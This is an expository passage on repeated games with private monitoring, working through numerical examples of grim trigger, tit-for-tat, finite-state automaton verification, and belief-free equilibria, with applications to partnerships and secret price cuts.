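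With a public device, Bhaskar and Obara also reach unequal payoffs. Player 1 defects while player 2 almost always cooperates, until a random public event ends this phase. Player 1 then cooperates if her last signal was c, which rewards player 2 for having cooperated. As errors vanish, player 1's payoff approaches (1+g+l)/(1+l), or 1.33 in the example, and player 2's approaches 0. If player 2 receives a c while player 1 is defecting for certain, at least one signal was wrong, and his next move depends on whether single or double errors are more common. The result therefore requires either ξ ≥ ε, or g ≥ l and a mild restriction on the errors, which independent errors satisfy when they are rare.

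### Three or more players

With more than two players, a player who sees a bad signal may not want to start defecting. Obara describes a player who thinks that one partner has started defecting while another is still cooperating, and who may prefer to go on cooperating so as not to alarm the second. He avoids this problem by using the harshest version of grim trigger, in which a single bad signal about anyone starts permanent defection, and by assuming that one bad signal is strong evidence that others have seen one too. A player's decision then depends on the probability she assigns to nobody having switched to defection yet.

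Sekiguchi applies the mixture to barter among traders in a ring, where each consumes the next one's goods and sees only their quality. A defection hurts the defector only after it has spread around the whole ring. With n traders, a defector gets 1+g per period for n−1 periods, so cooperation requires δ^(n−1) > g/(1+g). If g = 0.5, δ must exceed 0.577 for three traders and 0.760 for five.

### When errors coincide

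The strategies so far have relied on mixing because a first d signal gave a player no information about her partner's signal. If the two players' errors tend to coincide, a cooperator who receives d suspects that her partner also received d and is about to punish her, which gives her a reason to punish too.

Suppose each player's error rate stays at 0.1 and ξ, the probability that both err, rises from 0.01 (its value when errors are independent). As before, V_CC rises while V_CD and V_DC stay the same.

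| ξ | Belief after a first d | Threshold μ* | θ | V_CC | Is pure grim trigger an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.744 | 0.888 | 0.880 | No |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.738 | 0.900 | 0.883 | No |
| 0.03 | 0.7 | 0.731 | 0.913 | 0.886 | Yes |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.719 | 0.938 | 0.892 | Yes |
| 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.975 | 0.902 | Yes |

In the last row, ε is 0.02 and four in five of a player's errors coincide with one of her partner's. A first d lowers her belief from certainty to 0.02/0.10 = 0.2, below the threshold of 0.7, so she punishes. The players can start by cooperating with probability 1, and each gets 0.902, compared with 0.553 if they mixed at the threshold.

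If player 1 defects in the first period and receives d, she knows that her signal was wrong, because player 2 cooperated. His signal was probably wrong too, so she believes with probability 0.08/0.10 = 0.8 that he saw c, and she does best to return to cooperation. This option raises the value of defecting once from 0.789 to 0.791, still far short of 0.902. Bhaskar and Obara's proof covers the general case. The player gains from returning to cooperation only if she sees d, and the gain is only a discounted part of cooperation's advantage, which was larger before she defected.

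Pure grim trigger is possible for some discount factor only if the belief after a first d is below θ, which Bhaskar and Obara write as

ε² < ξ(1−3ε−2ξ).

With an error rate of 0.1, this requires ξ to be above 0.0111, slightly more than its value of 0.01 under independence. For the threshold at δ = 0.5, ξ must be at least 0.0267, which means that the players must share at least a little over a quarter of their errors. If they shared all of them, the signals would in effect be public.

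In the fruit trade, Bhaskar and van Damme find that more noise can make punishment easier to sustain. The parameter ρ measures the correlation in spoilage, from 0 for independent shipments to 1 for shipments that always spoil together, and e is the chance that a shipment spoils. A trader who sent good fruit and received bad believes with probability (1−ρ)(1−e) that the fruit she sent arrived intact. She punishes only if this probability is below her threshold for trading in the second season. With a threshold of 0.7 and ρ = 0.28, the probability is 0.713 when e = 0.01 and 0.684 when e = 0.05, so she punishes only in the second case. With much more spoilage, good fruit would no longer be worth sending.

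## Checking strategies that have finitely many states

Under grim trigger, a player who starts punishing never stops, so one threshold belief was enough to check the whole strategy. Many other strategies let players return to cooperation. Under tit-for-tat, a player cooperates after a good signal and defects after a bad one, so both players move in and out of punishment. Each player's belief about the other rises or falls with each signal, and there are infinitely many histories after which she might prefer to deviate. In a 2008 draft of their paper, Phelan and Skrzypacz wrote that "no one knows" was the answer in the literature to whether tit-for-tat is an equilibrium of a given game with private signals.

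Tit-for-tat and grim trigger are finite-state strategies, or automata. An automaton consists of a finite list of states, an action for each state, a rule for moving between states after each action and signal, and an initial state. If player 2 uses one, player 1 needs to track only her beliefs about his current state, as Mailath and Morris pointed out in papers from 2002 and 2006. For tit-for-tat, this belief is a single probability, but it can still take infinitely many values.

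### When signals are almost public

Mailath and Morris asked which equilibria of games with a public signal survive if the signal becomes slightly private. Monitoring is almost public if one can match each private signal to a value of some public signal so that the matched signals occur with nearly the same probabilities as the public ones, and each player is almost sure that everyone else's signal matches the same value as their own.

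A partnership game from their 2002 paper, with numbers that Phelan and Skrzypacz later gave it, illustrates this. Two partners work on a project that succeeds with probability 0.9 if both cooperate, 0.55 if one does and 0.3 if neither does. Each partner sees only a private outcome, good or bad, which differs from the project's true result with probability 0.025 (the noise), independently of the other's error. A partner gets 1 if her own outcome is good and loses 0.4 if she cooperates. The discount factor is 0.9.

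If both partners cooperate and one sees a bad outcome, the probability that the other has seen one too is 0.797. In the running prisoner's dilemma example with independent errors, this probability is 0.1, so the signals there are accurate but not almost public.

A strategy has bounded recall if behavior depends only on the last L signals, for some fixed number L. Tit-for-tat has bounded recall with L = 1, but grim trigger does not have bounded recall, because a single bad signal affects behavior forever. An equilibrium is strict if every deviation makes a player worse off. Mailath and Morris found that any strict equilibrium for public signals that has bounded recall remains an equilibrium when the private signals are close enough to the public one. With little noise, the players' last L signals probably all agree, so each player is nearly certain that the others are in the same state as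 she is. Since deviating makes her strictly worse off when she is certain, it still does when her doubt is small enough.

Grim trigger is a strict equilibrium of the partnership game without noise, but it is not an equilibrium when outcomes are private. Suppose both partners are certain to start by cooperating, and player 1 sees a bad outcome. She starts defecting, and her belief that player 2 is still cooperating is 0.203. A good outcome is then evidence that he is still cooperating, because the project succeeds more often with one cooperator than with none. Successive good outcomes raise her belief to 0.296, 0.408, 0.524 and 0.631. Under these payoffs she prefers to return to cooperation once the belief exceeds 0.529, so after four good outcomes she no longer wants to carry out the punishment. More accurate signals only delay this, to seven good outcomes when the noise is 0.001.

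Such a history is rare, but it breaks the equilibrium. The failure depends on which actions a good outcome is evidence for. If the project succeeded more often when both partners defected than when only one did, good outcomes would strengthen a punishing player's belief that the partner was punishing too, and grim trigger would remain an equilibrium with a little noise.

Even that case is fragile. Mailath and Morris split player 1's good signal into two kinds, one of which is relatively more likely when player 2 is still cooperating. After a long enough run of that kind, she again believes that he hasn't started punishing. They generalize this to any strict equilibrium for public signals that uses finitely many states and is "separating", which means roughly that some sequence of signals keeps players who start in different states apart forever, and they repeatedly choose different actions.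 If at least one player's private signals differ enough as evidence about the others' actions, some sequence of them makes her almost certain that all the others are in a state different from her own. She then prefers to act as they do, so the strategy is not an equilibrium however small the noise is.

Mailath and Morris give an example of a strategy with neither bounded recall nor separation, and it also stops being an equilibrium when signals are private. They did not know whether any strategy of this kind remains an equilibrium. Their negative result concerns strategies that players carry over unchanged from the public game, so it doesn't exclude equilibria in which players randomize at the start, as in Sekiguchi's mixture.

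Restricting players to bounded recall can shrink the set of equilibrium payoffs. Mailath and Morris cite a result of Harold Cole and Narayana Kocherlakota that this set collapses for some prisoner's dilemmas with noisy public signals if players must use symmetric strategies with bounded recall. With perfect monitoring, the restriction rules out almost no payoffs, because Mailath and Olszewski (2008) prove a folk theorem for bounded recall in *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring*.

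To repeat one action profile, such as mutual cooperation, each of two players plays her part if both followed the profile in each of the last L periods, or if both punished in each of those periods. Otherwise she punishes. Any deviation by one player is immediately visible, so neither needs to remember more than L periods. Payoffs that require a cycle of different profiles are harder to achieve, because a deviation can look like another part of the cycle. The players then reserve certain dates for actions that indicate whether the cycle or the punishment comes next.

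These equilibria persist if the signals become private, provided the signals stay very accurate and highly correlated. The result doesn't extend to independent errors. It also corrects an earlier proof by Mailath and Morris, who claimed a similar folk theorem in 2002 and later acknowledged that the strategy in their proof did not have bounded recall.

### What tit-for-tat is worth

Tit-for-tat is a strict equilibrium of the partnership game without noise, so by the result on bounded recall it remains an equilibrium if the noise is small enough. The theorem doesn't give a figure for how small the noise must be, but Phelan and Skrzypacz developed a method for calculating one, which applies whether or not the signals are close to public.

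Their method begins with the value of each combination of states. Call tit-for-tat's two states R (reward), in which a player cooperates, and P (punish), in which she defects. If player i is in state ω_i, the others are in states ω_−i, and the states prescribe the actions a, then

v_i(ω_i, ω_−i) = (1−δ) u_i(a) + δ Σ_y P(y | a) v_i(ω_i′, ω_−i′),

where ω_i′ and ω_−i′ are the states that follow after the signals y. This is the recursion for W_i with states in place of histories. It gives one linear equation for each combination of states, so tit-for-tat needs four. With noise of 0.025 the solution is as follows.

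| Player 1's state | Player 2 in R | Player 2 in P |
|---|---|---|
| R (cooperate) | 0.4396 | 0.3959 |
| P (defect) | 0.4359 | 0.4047 |

Under tit-for-tat, a player's next state depends only on the outcome she sees, not on her own action. Deviating once is therefore the same as acting for one period as if she were in the other state, and the table contains everything needed to compare the two. Cooperating instead of defecting raises her payoff by 0.0037 if player 2 is in R and lowers it by 0.0088 if he is in P, so she is indifferent when she believes he is in R with probability 0.704. Tit-for-tat is an equilibrium if this probability is always at least 0.704 when she is in R and at most 0.704 when she is in P.

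### Sets of beliefs

There are infinitely many histories to check, so Phelan and Skrzypacz track the set of beliefs a player could hold in each state. Their operator T takes one set of beliefs for each state. It applies Bayes' rule to every belief in these sets, for every action and signal, and groups the resulting beliefs by the player's next state. It then adds to each new set every weighted average of its members.

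In the partnership game each set is an interval of probabilities that player 2 is in R. He will be in R next period if he has just seen a good outcome, so player 1's new belief is the probability that he did, given her own action and outcome. Suppose her belief is 0.972, she cooperates and she sees a bad outcome. She sees a bad outcome with probability 0.12 if he cooperated and 0.4525 if he defected. The probability that she sees a bad outcome while he sees a good one is 0.0244 in either case, because exactly one of them must err. Her new belief is therefore

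0.0244 / (0.972 × 0.12 + 0.028 × 0.4525) = 0.189.

Start with no restriction at all, so that any belief is possible in either state, and apply T repeatedly.

| Applications of T | Beliefs in state R | Beliefs in state P |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.921 to 0.972 | 0.035 to 0.203 |
| 2 | 0.923 to 0.972 | 0.036 to 0.189 |
| Limit | 0.923 to 0.972 | 0.036 to 0.189 |

To three decimal places, the intervals stop changing after two rounds. They are narrow because the latest outcome is strong evidence about what the partner has just seen, which alone determines his state under tit-for-tat. Every belief in the R interval is above 0.704 and every belief in the P interval is below it, so both players want to follow tit-for-tat.

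That conclusion required checking only the four endpoints of the two intervals. Because the payoff from any fixed plan is linear in the belief, a player who prefers to follow the strategy at both endpoints of an interval also prefers to follow it everywhere in between.

The ends are also enough to compute the next round of intervals. Bayes' rule is not linear, but the posterior from an average of two beliefs always lies between the posteriors from those two beliefs, so each end of a new interval must come from an end of an old one. With three or more states for the other player, the intervals become higher-dimensional shapes, and the same argument applies to their extreme points. Phelan and Skrzypacz report that a computer finds the limit for tit-for-tat in less than a second.

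The belief sets don't depend on payoffs, since Bayes' rule involves only the strategies and the signal probabilities. One can therefore change the payoffs and check the same four beliefs again. If each player prefers to follow the strategy by at least some fixed positive margin at every extreme belief, the strategies remain an equilibrium after small changes in the payoffs or the discount factor.

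### From beliefs to equilibrium

The intervals in the table describe beliefs after the players have used tit-for-tat for a long time, but whether the strategy is an equilibrium also depends on how the players start. Phelan and Skrzypacz allow a device that privately recommends an initial state to each player. The recommendations may be correlated, which is consistent with continuation play under private monitoring being a correlated equilibrium. If each player's initial state is certain, the device is trivial and the result is an ordinary sequential equilibrium.

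Their Theorem 1 gives a test for one particular start. The test begins with the beliefs that the device creates and repeatedly applies a version of T that keeps the old beliefs while adding new ones, so the sets can only grow, and they converge. The automaton and the device form an equilibrium if and only if no one-shot deviation is profitable at any extreme point of the limiting sets.

The "if" part follows from linearity, because the limiting sets contain every belief that a history can produce. For the "only if" part, suppose a deviation is profitable at some extreme point. Finite histories may never lead exactly to that belief, but some lead arbitrarily close to it. Payoffs are continuous in beliefs, so the deviation is also profitable after a history that leads close enough.

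Theorem 2 addresses the broader question of whether some way of starting the players would make the automaton an equilibrium. It is enough to try starts drawn from a stationary distribution, a distribution over combinations of states that play leaves unchanged from one period to the next. Drawing from it is like putting the players into a game that has been running for a long time and telling each only her current state.

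If the strategies form an equilibrium from some starting distribution over states, they also form one from a stationary distribution. With a stationary start, a player who knows only her current state has a belief that averages the beliefs she would hold after each history that could have led there. This average lies inside the set of beliefs that those histories produce, so a stationary start creates no beliefs outside the sets that arise in long-run play from any other start.

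For tit-for-tat with noise of 0.025, the signal probabilities give a stationary distribution in which both players are in R with probability 0.691, both are in P with probability 0.260, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 0.024. (Phelan and Skrzypacz print 0.659, 0.264 and 0.038, which are the values for noise of 0.04.) Under this distribution, a player told to start in R believes with probability 0.966 that her partner is in R, and a player told to start in P believes this with probability 0.086. Both beliefs lie inside the limiting intervals.

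Under tit-for-tat, play can also move from any combination of states to any other. Phelan and Skrzypacz prove that, in this case, a player's belief after a long enough history depends almost entirely on what she has seen, whatever her initial belief. T therefore has only one nonempty set of limits, which it reaches from any starting point. Checking incentives on that set is decisive, because if they fail there, no choice of starting point can restore them.

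Grim trigger lacks this property because players never leave mutual defection. In its only stationary distribution, both players defect forever. This is an equilibrium, so grim trigger passes the test in Theorem 2 without any cooperation. Finding out whether it can support cooperation requires choosing a start and using Theorem 1.

### Which starts work

Phelan and Skrzypacz also give a way to find, all at once, the starts that work. For each state of the automaton, they begin with the set of beliefs at which a player is willing to follow the automaton today. They then delete any belief that some action and signal could turn into one outside the set for her next state, and repeat this until there is nothing left to delete. A start works if and only if the initial beliefs lie in the sets that remain.

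With noise of 0.025 and a cooperation cost of 0.4, the sets that remain are [0.704, 1] for state R and [0, 0.704] for state P. Both players can therefore start in R with certainty, for a payoff of 0.440 each, or in P, for 0.405 each. They cannot knowingly start in different states, because the player in R would be certain that her partner was about to defect.

If the noise rises to 0.04, tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium, however play starts. The threshold rises to 0.918, while the beliefs in state R run from 0.883 to 0.955. Tit-for-tat fails when a player who has been defecting and seeing bad outcomes for a long time sees one good outcome. It requires her to cooperate, but she is only 88 per cent sure that her partner saw a good outcome too, which is below the threshold. With these payoffs, the same calculation shows that tit-for-tat works only up to a noise of about 0.038.

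With noise back at 0.025, lowering the cost of cooperation from 0.4 to 0.357 reduces the threshold from 0.704 to 0.196. This makes the incentive condition easier to satisfy in state R but harder in state P, because a player will now defect only if she is at least 80 per cent sure that her partner is defecting too.

Suppose both players are certain to start in R, and player 1 cooperates and sees a bad outcome. She knows that player 2 cooperated, so either the project failed anyway or she misread a success. She therefore believes with probability 0.203 that he saw a good outcome and will cooperate. This is just above the threshold, so she prefers to cooperate, and tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium from this start.

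A little initial doubt solves the problem. Phelan and Skrzypacz consider a device that puts both players in R with probability 0.8, both in P with probability 0.14, and only one in R with probability 0.03 for each player. A player told to start in R then believes with probability 0.964 that her partner is in R. If she sees a bad outcome, another possible explanation is now that he defected and caused the project to fail. He would probably have noticed the failure too, so her belief that he will cooperate falls to 0.185, and she is willing to defect.

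| Start, with cooperation cost 0.357 | Belief after cooperating and seeing a bad outcome | Equilibrium? | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in R for certain | 0.203 in the first period | No | 0.473 |
| Phelan and Skrzypacz's device | 0.185 in the first period | Yes | 0.465 |
| Stationary distribution | 0.186 in the first period | Yes | 0.460 |
| Both in P for certain | At most 0.189 | Yes | 0.429 |

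Starting in mutual punishment makes tit-for-tat an equilibrium because the players are never as sure of each other as they would be if both were certain to start in R. During play, a player's belief that her partner is in R never exceeds 0.972, so her belief after a bad outcome is at most 0.189. This doubt serves the same purpose as Sekiguchi's mixing in the first period, though much less of it is enough. By the same calculation, any initial belief up to 0.988 would be low enough for a player in R. Mutual punishment is the only start without a device that makes tit-for-tat an equilibrium here, but it gives the lowest payoff of all the starts that do.

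### Price wars

Phelan and Skrzypacz then apply the method to secret price cuts. Two firms privately set prices between 0 and 4 in steps of 0.01. There are usually five customers, but with a small probability, again called the noise, there are fewer or more. Each customer buys from the cheaper firm with probability 0.95, or picks either firm with equal probability if the prices are the same. A firm sees only how many customers it served, up to five, so it would know the other's sales if the total were always five. The discount factor is 0.95.

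Firms can collude by taking turns. One firm charges 3.99 and the other 4, so the first gets most of the customers, and they swap roles in the next period. If the wrong firm gets the majority, both charge 0 until the customers split 3 to 2, which determines whose turn it is. This is an equilibrium when the number of customers is always five, but not with noise. Consider a firm that sells to exactly two customers every period. It alternates between undercutting and punishment, whichever it began in. After a long even number of periods, it is back in the state where it began, but its belief about its rival is the same whichever state that was, because the influence of the start has died out. Equilibrium would then require it to be indifferent between charging 3.99 and charging 0, and it isn't. Phelan and Skrzypacz suspect that the same problem affects turn-taking more generally.

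In a simpler strategy, each firm charges 4 after serving one to four of its five possible customers. After serving none or all five, it responds with a price war, charging 0 for the next period. When each unit costs 1 to produce, this strategy is an equilibrium with noise up to 0.04, provided a device draws the initial states from the stationary distribution, in which both firms start at the high price nine times out of ten.

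With these parameters, the strategies don't form an equilibrium if each firm starts out certain of its rival's price. Suppose a firm is sure that its rival is charging 4, cuts its own price to 0 and serves one customer. At that price it should have attracted nearly all the customers, so most likely only one came. The rival would then have served nobody and would start a price war, so the probability the firm assigns to the rival charging 4 next falls to 0.104. Under its strategy, the firm should charge 4 because it served one customer, but at that belief it prefers not to.

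If the firm had been 99.4 per cent sure instead, its belief would fall only to 0.265, and it would be willing to charge 4. When both firms charge 0, a firm serves exactly one of five customers about 16 per cent of the time, so a rival already in a price war would be a good explanation of what happened, even if the firm initially thought that unlikely.

If production costs nothing, a one-period price war is too mild, because the firms earn zero for that period instead of losing money. In Phelan and Skrzypacz's longer version, a firm that serves none or five customers charges 0 until it has seen two periods in a row with between one and four customers. This is an equilibrium when the total number of customers is always five, and by Mailath and Morris's theorem it remains one if the noise is small enough. The computed limit on the noise is 4 in 10 million if customers choose the cheaper firm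 with probability 0.9, and 4 in a billion if that probability is 0.95. At 0.95, the one-period war was an equilibrium with noise of 0.04, about ten million times as much, though with a different production cost.

The firms need to agree on whether there is a war and on which period of it they are in. In one example, the noise is 1 in 100 million and customers choose the cheaper firm with probability 0.95. A firm starts out certain that its rival is charging 4, cuts its price to 0 and serves nobody. Either there were five customers and all of them chose the more expensive firm, which has probability 0.05⁵ or about 1 in 3.2 million, or there was only one customer who did so, which is far less likely. The firm concludes that its rival almost certainly served five and has started a war too, and that there is only a 1 in 6,250 chance that the rival served one and will keep charging 4.

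In the next period the firm is supposed to charge 0, but suppose it charges a price between 0 and 4 and serves four of the five customers. If the rival is at war and charging 0, this is very unlikely, because four customers must have picked the more expensive firm. If the rival is charging 4, it is an ordinary result. The firm had thought it unlikely that the rival was charging 4, but the sales figure offsets this, and the firm now thinks the rival is about equally likely to be in the second period of a war or charging 4. The firm is supposed to charge 0 for one more period, but with this much doubt it prefers a higher price.

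The firm itself deviates in both steps of this history, and a sequential equilibrium must give the right incentives after deviations too. Two-period wars may still be possible in a sequential equilibrium with a different rule for what a firm does after its own deviations. Phelan and Skrzypacz acknowledge in general that an automaton can fail their test while another with the same behavior along the path of play passes it.

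### The best reply as a decision problem

Michihiro Kandori and Ichiro Obara, in a 2010 manuscript, specify a player's strategy only for histories in which that player has never deviated. If player 2 uses an automaton, player 1 faces a POMDP, a decision problem with a hidden state, which here is the current state of player 2's automaton. Player 1's observations are her private signals. Solving the POMDP gives her best plan after every history, including those in which she has deviated. The automaton is an equilibrium if following it from the initial belief is one of her best plans.

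Player 1 can use any strategy in this problem, including ones that no finite automaton could carry out. Player 2 never suspects a deviation, so her behavior after one doesn't affect his incentives and can be as complicated as it needs to be.

Suppose both players in the running prisoner's dilemma use grim trigger, starting in state σ_C with probability 0.744 and in σ_D otherwise. If grim trigger requires a player in σ_D to defect for good whatever happens, it fails Phelan and Skrzypacz's test. A player who starts in σ_D, cooperates by accident and sees c believes with probability 0.867 that her partner is cooperating, so she would rather go on cooperating. The mixture passes under Kandori and Obara's approach, because the solution to her decision problem already prescribes cooperation after that history.

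Restricting player 2 to an automaton keeps the problem manageable, but the POMDP approach also applies to other strategies. *An Approach to Stochastic Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Hidden Actions* (2023) proves that if all players but one base their actions on compressed summaries of what they know, the remaining player's best reply again solves a POMDP, and one of her best replies uses the same kind of summary.

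### Software that checks automata

Kandori and Obara showed in a manuscript that the method was possible in principle, and Iwasaki and colleagues turned it into a program in 2012. The program takes a description of the game and an automaton, solves the linear equations for the values, and passes player 1's decision problem to standard POMDP software. The conversion requires some care because an observation in the usual POMDP depends on the hidden state that comes next, while a signal in a repeated game depends on the state in which the other player has just acted.

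Iwasaki and colleagues searched every automaton with up to three states for a prisoner's dilemma with accurate private signals. With two actions and two signals, there are 2³ × 3⁶ = 5,832 of these. In the short version of the paper, they report that after removing duplicates they found only eleven that were equilibria for a reasonably wide range of signal probabilities, and only one of those was more efficient than grim trigger. Under that strategy, which they call two-period mutual punishment, a player starts by cooperating, defects after seeing a defection, and returns to cooperation after seeing two defections in a row while punishing.

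Under this strategy, a player forgives her partner only after seeing him defect, because a run of defections is a sign that both are punishing and can return to cooperation together. A good signal during punishment suggests that he hasn't started punishing yet, and if she returned to cooperation then, she would probably meet his punishment later. Calculations with the same program showed that tit-for-tat works better when signals are almost public, and that mutual punishment fails there.

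The version with one period of punishment is the strategy known as Pavlov, or "win-stay, lose-shift". It was too forgiving to be an equilibrium for the parameters in the 2012 search. Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues (2015), in *How Is Cooperation/Collusion Sustained in Repeated Multimarket Contact with Observation Errors?*, worked out exactly when it is one, for signals in which a double error is more likely than an error by one given player alone. There are two lower bounds on the discount factor. If g = l, one of them is

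δ ≥ g/X, where X = 1−ε−ξ − √[(ξ−ε)² + 4ε(1−2ε−ξ)].

With no errors, X is 1 and the condition is δ ≥ g. In the running prisoner's dilemma with g = l = 0.5 and strongly correlated errors (ε = 0.02 and ξ = 0.08), this lower bound on δ is 0.796 and the other is 0.640, so one-period punishment is an equilibrium at δ = 0.8. It gives each player a payoff of 0.900. Grim trigger is also an equilibrium at this discount factor, but it gives only 0.687 because cooperation never resumes after the first false alarm.

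This condition comes from a verification method that Iwasaki and three of the same colleagues published in 2014. For each state of the automaton, the method finds the range of beliefs at which starting from that state is at least as good as any one-shot extension. A one-shot extension is a plan that chooses any action now and then, depending on the next signal, continues from any state of the automaton. There are finitely many of these plans, eight for grim trigger. If a player's belief can never leave these ranges, and the automaton always has her in a state whose range contains her belief, the automaton is an equilibrium. After her own mistakes, she continues from a state whose range contains her belief.

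For grim trigger in the original running example with independent errors, these are the ranges found earlier, 0.744 to 0.977 for σ_C and 0 to 0.744 for σ_D. Under pure grim trigger, each player starts out certain that the other is cooperating. That initial belief of 1 is in neither range, so the method rejects pure grim trigger without requiring a guess about which deviation to try.

The 2015 paper applies the method to firms that meet in two markets. Using one-period punishment separately in each market is an equilibrium whenever it is an equilibrium in one market alone, but the firms gain nothing from meeting in both. An exhaustive search of small automata found a better strategy, which Iwasaki and colleagues call "locally cautioning". A firm that sees defections in both markets defects in only one. It keeps cooperating in the other and returns to full cooperation after one period of mutual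 cooperation there, whatever happens in the market where it is punishing. Continued cooperation in one market lets the firms coordinate their return to full cooperation. No other small automaton that was an equilibrium gave a higher payoff.

The computation needed for exhaustive searches of this kind grows quickly. For the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, going from three states to four raises the number of automata from 5,832 to 1,048,576, each with its own decision problem to solve. Earlier algorithms for games with hidden states avoided enumeration by repeatedly discarding dominated strategies, but as Iwasaki and colleagues note, they can't find cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating is a dominated action.

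## Strategies that make beliefs irrelevant

Verifying the equilibria in the last two sections required checking what players would believe after every history. Some strategies make this check unnecessary. Suppose player 2's strategy makes cooperating and defecting worth the same to player 1, whatever she has seen. Player 1 then needs no belief about her history to decide what to do. If his strategy does the same for her, both are playing best replies after every pair of private histories. Michele Piccione used this idea in 2002 to prove the first folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring, and Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki proved the same result that year with a much simpler construction.

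Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004) turned the idea into a general definition in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*. An equilibrium is belief-free if, for every pair of private histories, each player's continuation strategy is a best reply to the other's. Such an equilibrium is sequential, because a strategy that is optimal for every private history of the other player is optimal under any belief about that history.

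### Keeping the partner indifferent

In Ely and Välimäki's two-state strategy, a player cooperates in state R and defects in state P. She moves from R to P with some probability after seeing d, and from P to R with some probability after seeing c. Otherwise she stays in her current state. In the running example, both probabilities can equal the same number, q.

Let V_R and V_P be player 1's values when player 2 is in R and in P. If he is in R, she gains 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 today by defecting instead of cooperating. Her defection also raises the chance that he sees d from 0.1 to 0.9, and so raises the chance that he moves to P by 0.8q. The two actions are worth the same if

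0.25 = 0.5 × 0.8q × (V_R − V_P), so q(V_R − V_P) = 0.625.

If he is in P, cooperating costs her 0.25 today and raises the chance that he returns to R by 0.8q, which gives the same equation. Now suppose she cooperates while he is in R and defects while he is in P:

V_R = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (V_R − 0.1 × 0.625), so V_R = 0.9375.

V_P = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (V_P + 0.1 × 0.625), so V_P = 0.0625.

The difference is 0.875, and q = 0.625/0.875 = 5/7. All four combinations of his state and her action confirm the two values.

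| Player 2's state | Player 1's action | Today's part | Chance that he is in R next | Expected value next period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | C | 0.5 | 0.929 | 0.875 | 0.9375 |
| R | D | 0.75 | 0.357 | 0.375 | 0.9375 |
| P | C | −0.25 | 0.643 | 0.625 | 0.0625 |
| P | D | 0 | 0.071 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

The full-history value W_1 therefore depends only on player 2's state. Player 1's continuation value, 0.9375μ + 0.0625(1−μ), is still an average over what player 2 may have seen. Her belief μ therefore affects how much she expects to earn, but not what she should do, since every plan gives her the same amount.

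If both players start in R, each gets 0.9375, compared with 0.587 from mixing over grim trigger. The strategy also works regardless of how the players' errors are correlated, because player 1's payoff depends on how often player 2 sees d after each of her actions, and that frequency is the same whether or not his errors coincide with hers. Pure grim trigger worked only with shared errors.

For another discount factor, the same steps give q = (5/7)(1−δ)/δ. This is a probability only if 5(1−δ) ≤ 7δ, so δ must be at least 5/12, or about 0.417. Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues (2016), in *Repeated multimarket contact with observation errors*, state the condition for any prisoner's dilemma in which each signal is wrong with probability e. In the notation used here, it is

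δ ≥ max(g, l) / [1 − 2e − e(g+l) + max(g, l)],

and the payoff from starting in R is 1 − eg/(1−2e). The discount factor does not appear in the payoff. More patient players simply punish less often. With δ = 0.9, q falls to 0.079 and each player still gets 0.9375.

Cooperation declines over time. By symmetry, both players cooperate with the same probability. With q = 5/7, this probability moves one seventh of the way towards one half each period, reaching 0.73 in the sixth. Under grim trigger, it falls towards zero.

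Because g equals l in the example, an even simpler strategy has the same effect. *A Simple Exposition of Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Olszewski, 2007) uses a version that depends only on the last signal. A player cooperates after c and defects with a fixed probability after d, whatever she did herself. In the running example that probability is 5/6. Defecting today gains player 1 0.5, and it raises the chance that player 2 defects tomorrow by 0.8 × 5/6 = 2/3. His defection would lower her payoff by 1.5, so she expects to lose 1 tomorrow, which is worth 0.5 today. The calculation does not depend on what either player has seen in the past.

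### A recursion for intervals of payoffs

The method of Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti fails under private monitoring because players do not know which continuation payoffs the others expect. A belief-free equilibrium avoids this problem because player 1's continuation payoff depends only on player 2's history. Player 2 therefore knows this payoff, and player 1 doesn't need to know it. Player 2 can "promise" player 1 a payoff that varies with his own action and signal, keep track of it privately, and deliver it through his future play.

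Ely and colleagues build their recursion on this. For each period they define a regime, which lists the actions that are optimal for each player. The list cannot depend on a player's own history. A plan that is a best reply to player 2's continuation play remains one whatever player 1 has seen, because player 1's past signals do not change what player 2 will do. In the example, the regime is {C, D} for both players in every period.

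Given a regime, an interval of payoffs for player 1 generates a new interval. A payoff v belongs to the new interval if player 2 has an action, possibly random, and promises from the old interval that give player 1 exactly v from every action in her regime and no more than v from any other action. In the example, the highest payoff in the new interval is 0.469 + 0.5b, where b is the highest available promise. Player 2 delivers it by cooperating, promising b after c, and promising b − 0.625 after d.

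If a is the lowest continuation payoff player 1 can be promised, his lowest payoff comes from defecting and equals 0.031 + 0.5a. His feasible payoffs lie between −0.5 and 1.5. Successive rounds shrink this interval to [−0.219, 1.219], [−0.078, 1.078] and [−0.008, 1.008], and the limit is [0.0625, 0.9375].

The upper formula and the best symmetric payoff are the same as with a public signal and a public coin, but the calculation here needs only two numbers per player and no common signal.

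Each player alone determines the other's payoff, so any equilibrium payoff for one can go with any for the other, and the equilibrium payoffs for a given sequence of regimes form a rectangle. A strategy also never needs more than two states. For instance, player 2 gives player 1 a payoff of 0.5 by starting in R or P with equal probability.

Unequal payoffs above 0.9375 require regimes that change over time. Suppose that in some periods player 1 can defect without consequences and get up to 1.5, while player 2 must still be willing to cooperate. He loses 0.5 by cooperating, so his incentive must come from how she treats him in the other periods. In the formulas that Ely and colleagues derive for very patient players, each regime gives a player a highest and a lowest payoff, and the weighted average of the highest payoffs across regimes must be at least that of the lowest. Player 2's highest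 and lowest payoffs are 0.9375 and 0.0625 in ordinary periods, and −0.5625 and 0.0625 in periods when player 1 defects freely. These periods can therefore have a weight of at most 7/12. At that weight she gets about 1.27 and he gets 0.0625. Bhaskar and Obara's unequal equilibrium approached 1.33 and 0, but only as the errors vanished.

### Payoffs that stay out of reach

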